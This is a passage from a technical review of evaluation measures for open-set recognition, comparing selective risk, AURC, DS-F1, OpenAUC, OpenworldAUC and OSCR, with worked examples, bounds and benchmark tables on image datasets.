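Li and colleagues, in the paper that proposes separate novelty and confidence scores, adapt these terms to test sets that contain new samples. They calculate coverage over base samples only. An accepted answer counts as wrong if the input is new or if the classifier misnames a base sample. Let c be the coverage, m the share of base samples that the system accepts and misnames, f the share of new samples that it accepts, and ρ the class ratio. Then

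selective risk = (m + ρ × f) / (c + ρ × f)

The class ratio ρ appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If a system correctly classifies 85% of base samples, misclassifies 5%, rejects the other 10% and accepts 20% of new samples, its selective risk is 8% when ρ is 0.1, 23% when ρ is 1 and 71% when ρ is 10. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverages, so it also depends on the ratio. Lower AURC values are better.

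In return, AURC can distinguish systems that OpenAUC cannot. Detectors A and B from the previous section each have 80 correctly named base samples, 20 misnamed ones and 100 new samples. A ranks all base samples above the new ones, while B puts the misnamed base samples at the bottom. Both get an OpenAUC of 0.8 because they rank every correctly named base sample above every new one. The two detectors differ in how they rank correctly named base samples against misnamed ones, which OpenAUC never compares. At a coverage of 80%, a fifth of A's accepted answers are wrong and none of B's are.

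Selective risk averaged over all coverages (AURC) is 0.20 for A and 0.12 for B. B's AURC is above zero because B must accept all the new samples before its coverage can exceed 80%. With 10 new samples instead of 100, B's AURC would be 0.04, and with 1,000 it would be 0.19. A's would stay at 0.20 because A accepts every base sample before any new one.

### Two scores, two thresholds

The example also shows why two scores can help. A system could use A's score to reject new samples and B's score to reject doubtful answers, accepting an input only if it passes both thresholds. In March 2026, Li and colleagues introduced two measures for such systems, DS-F1 and DS-AURC ("DS" stands for double scoring).

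For a given pair of thresholds, precision here means the share of accepted inputs that are correctly named base samples, and recall means the share of all base samples that the system accepts and names correctly. Their harmonic mean, F1, simplifies to

F1 = 2 × correct accepted answers / (all accepted inputs + all base samples)

DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds reaches. DS-AURC is an area like AURC. Several pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so at each coverage it uses the pair with the lowest risk. For detectors A and B, this gives:

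| | A alone | B alone | A for novelty, B for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best F1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| AURC or DS-AURC | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

With both scores, the system can reach full coverage without accepting any new samples, so the risk never exceeds 20%.

A pair of scores can never do worse on DS-F1 or DS-AURC than either score alone, because the other score's threshold can always be set low enough to accept every input. Li and colleagues prove this and present it as a guarantee, but it also means that an improvement in either measure is not in itself evidence that a second score is useful. The size of the improvement matters, and so does whether it remains when the thresholds are chosen without the test labels.

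They measured the size on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The confidence score was always the largest softmax probability, and they combined it with each of 18 other scores. The new images came either from datasets similar to the base images or from very different ones. The table compares the best single score with the best pair:

| Base images | New images | F1, best single score | DS-F1, best pair | AURC, best single score | DS-AURC, best pair |
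|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | similar | 67.42% | 67.67% | 19.8% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | very different | 58.03% | 59.16% | 33.6% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet | similar | 70.55% | 70.70% | 24.1% | 22.6% |
| ImageNet | very different | 79.37% | 79.60% | 9.3% | 7.7% |

The gains in F1 are small, especially for similar images. The gains in AURC are clearer, except on CIFAR-100 with similar images. The score that combines best with the softmax probability need not perform well alone. The Gram score, for example, had the worst AURC on CIFAR-100 with very different images (54.9%), but the best DS-AURC when combined with the softmax probability.

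Better training with SURE+, a recipe from the same paper, helped more. SURE+ combines stronger changes to the training images with averaging of the network's weights and a more stable optimiser. With the softmax probability alone, it raised DS-F1 on CIFAR-100 from 67.4% to 70.7% for similar images and from 57.0% to 61.4% for very different ones. It also raised base accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%.

A further experiment addressed the problem of test labels. Li and colleagues set the thresholds on validation data, with CIFAR-10 as the new images, and then tested them with handwritten digits as the new images. The second score came from ReAct, which limits unusually large feature values before computing a novelty score:

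| Scores | F1 with thresholds from validation data | F1 with the best thresholds for the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| ReAct | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Both | 26.0% | 31.9% |

Using both scores still helps when the thresholds come from other data, but only by about one point over ReAct alone. Poorly chosen thresholds worsen the result by almost six points, so ReAct alone with a well-chosen threshold does better than both scores with poorly chosen thresholds. DS-F1 corresponds to the 31.9%, which no user could have reached without labels for the digits.

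The low values in this table also show the effect of the class ratio. If the system accepts every input, F1 is 2 × base accuracy / (2 + ρ), and the best threshold must do at least as well. With a base accuracy of about 77%, an F1 of 27.2% is therefore possible only if the test set has at least 3.7 new images for each base image. The class ratio probably also helps explain why F1 and AURC on CIFAR-100 are worse for very different new images than for similar ones, although very different images are usually easier to detect. Comparing these measures between test sets therefore requires checking the ratios.

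### What a high score guarantees

Hua and colleagues argue that a high OpenworldAUC guarantees good results on new samples at any class ratio. With u for the OpenworldAUC and a for the miss rate on base samples at some threshold, they prove that

hit rate on new samples ≥ 1 − (1 − u) / a

This holds because a pair of one base sample and one new sample does not count towards u if the system gets both wrong at this threshold. If either has a wrong name, the pair does not count. If both have the right name, the detector must have flagged the base sample and accepted the new one, so the pair is in the wrong order and does not count either. Pairs of two failures make up a share a × (1 − hit rate) of all pairs, so this share cannot exceed 1 − u.

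The bound is correct but weak, because it is above zero only if a is greater than 1 − u. GMoP's average OpenworldAUC over eleven datasets is 0.609, so the system would have to miss more than 39% of base samples for the bound to be above zero. To guarantee a hit rate of 50%, it would have to miss 78% of them, and few users would choose such a threshold.

Knowing the two accuracies as well gives a much better bound. The curve starts at a miss rate of 1 − base accuracy, never falls, and never rises above the new accuracy. To the left of a, it is no higher than the hit rate at a, which gives

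hit rate ≥ (u − new accuracy × (1 − a)) / (a − (1 − base accuracy))

On the flower photographs, GMoP has a base accuracy of 96.5%, a new accuracy of 77.2% and an OpenworldAUC of 72.8%. At a miss rate of 10%, this bound guarantees a hit rate of about 51%, whereas the original bound is negative. The joint score is therefore more informative when a paper also reports the separate accuracies.

*OpenAUC* gives a similar bound for systems without h. The TPR is at least 1 − (1 − OpenAUC) / FPR, where FPR is again the share of base samples that the system flags. The same inequality holds with AUROC in place of OpenAUC, and because AUROC is never smaller, its bound is at least as strong. On the easy bird species, the paper's own method has an OpenAUC of 80.2% and an AUROC of 88.8%, so the OpenAUC bound is positive only above an FPR of about 20%, while the AUROC bound is positive above about 11%.

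The joint measures were motivated by systems like the two in the four-image example, which separate detection and classification scores cannot distinguish. A joint score normally can. The only changes it does not reflect are those that affect no correctly named pair, and these do not affect the system's correct answers either.

### Training on the measures

A measure that counts pairs can also serve as a training goal. It compares the detector's scores, and gradient-based training cannot optimise a comparison directly, so researchers replace it with a smooth penalty for pairs in the wrong order. They also need stand-ins for new samples, which are not available in training.

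*OpenAUC* makes stand-ins by blending the internal features of two images from different base classes. Its training objective adds a ranking penalty to the usual classification loss, but applies the penalty only to base images that the network currently names correctly. For comparison, an uncoupled version applies the penalty to all base images. The OpenAUC results, in per cent with their reported spreads, are:

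| Dataset | Ordinary network, well trained | Uncoupled objective | OpenAUC objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.1 ± 0.2 | 99.3 ± 0.2 | 99.4 ± 0.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.9 ± 0.4 | 94.0 ± 0.9 | 95.0 ± 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.1 ± 1.7 | 87.6 ± 1.9 | 89.2 ± 1.9 |
| CIFAR+10 | 93.2 ± 0.6 | 93.6 ± 1.0 | 95.2 ± 0.7 |
| CIFAR+50 | 90.2 ± 0.4 | 92.0 ± 0.5 | 93.6 ± 0.3 |
| TinyImageNet | 74.3 ± 3.9 | 74.0 ± 4.0 | 75.9 ± 4.1 |

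CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 have four base classes from CIFAR-10 and 10 or 50 new ones from CIFAR-100. The coupled objective has the higher average on all six datasets. Its lead of 1.6 points on CIFAR+50 is large compared with the spreads, but its lead of 1.9 points on TinyImageNet is less than half of either spread. Those spreads probably come partly from the random choice of base classes, which makes some runs harder for every method, so comparing the methods run by run would be more informative.

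On the bird photographs, the network trained with the new objective had a base accuracy of 86.2%, the same as the well-trained ordinary network. OpenAUC rose by 0.4, 0.7 and 1.7 points on the easy, medium and hard species, and AUROC rose by 0.5, 0.9 and 1.8. All of the improvement was in detection, so AUROC and accuracy would have shown it without the joint measure.

Hua and colleagues designed GMoP to maximise OpenworldAUC. It uses separate prompts for its detectors and for g. The prompt for h is handwritten and fixed, because tuning h on base classes made it worse at naming new classes. A single prompt for all three tasks did much worse.

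GMoP's average OpenworldAUC was 60.9%, compared with 59.0% for the next best method, DePT-Kg, and it had the highest score on eight of the eleven datasets. On three of those eight, it led by only 0.07 points, which is well within the variation between runs. GMoP beat DePT-Kg by 8 points on a dataset of satellite images, and without that dataset its average lead would be 1.3 points instead of 1.9.

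About two thirds of GMoP's advantage over DePT-Kg comes from parts of its design other than the coupling of the two stages, such as the separate prompts. GMoP still averaged 60.3% without the coupling, which gives extra weight to pairs that the classifiers are likely to name correctly. In a harder test, with prompts tuned on ImageNet classes and these classes mixed with those of seven other datasets, GMoP averaged 43.7% and the next best method 43.2%.

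### Objections to a single area

Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, use the OSCR curve as their main measure but warn that the area under it, like AUROC, covers every possible threshold, while a system in use has only one. The detectors Early and Late, which have the same AUROC, also have the same OpenAUC, 0.80, when the base classifier is perfect. But at a threshold that lets through only 5% of new samples, Early accepts 19% of base samples and Late accepts 47%.

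*OpenAUC* concedes the point for uses such as self-driving, where a system must catch nearly all unfamiliar objects. It suggests a partial OpenAUC covering only the range where few new samples get through, but notes that this is harder to optimise. Rabinowitz and colleagues instead read the curve at fixed points. They also calculate the correct classification rate separately for each base class, because a good average can hide classes the system recognises badly once the threshold is strict enough to reject most new samples.

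The joint scores also have no fixed chance level. A detector that assigns random scores has an AUROC of 0.5, but its OpenAUC is half the base accuracy, and its OpenworldAUC is half the product of the two accuracies. A low value can therefore result from a hard classification task rather than a bad detector. GMoP's OpenworldAUC on photographs of aircraft is 11.4%, although its AUROC is 71.2%, because its classifiers misclassify most of the aircraft.

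This supports van den Bergh and colleagues' warning against relying only on joint measures. Researchers now often follow this advice. Bahavan and colleagues, for example, report AUROC and base accuracy alongside an OSCR score.

The table below compares the measures. "Base" means that a measure checks the class names assigned to base samples only, and "both" means that it also checks those assigned to new samples. Independence from the class ratio assumes that the distribution of scores within each group stays the same when the ratio changes.

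| Measure | Counts detection | Counts classification | Independent of the class ratio | Needs no chosen threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Harmonic mean of base and new accuracy | no | both | yes | yes |
| Overall accuracy | yes | both | no | no |
| Open-set F-score | partly | base | no | no |
| OOSA | yes | base | only with a fixed weight | no |
| OSCR curve | yes | base | yes | yes, but it is not a single number |
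| OpenAUC | yes | base | yes | yes |
| OpenworldAUC | yes | both | yes | yes |
| AURC on a mixed test set | yes | base | no | yes |
| DS-F1 | yes | base | no | no, it uses the best pair for the test set |
| DS-AURC | yes | base | no | yes, but it uses the best pair at each coverage |
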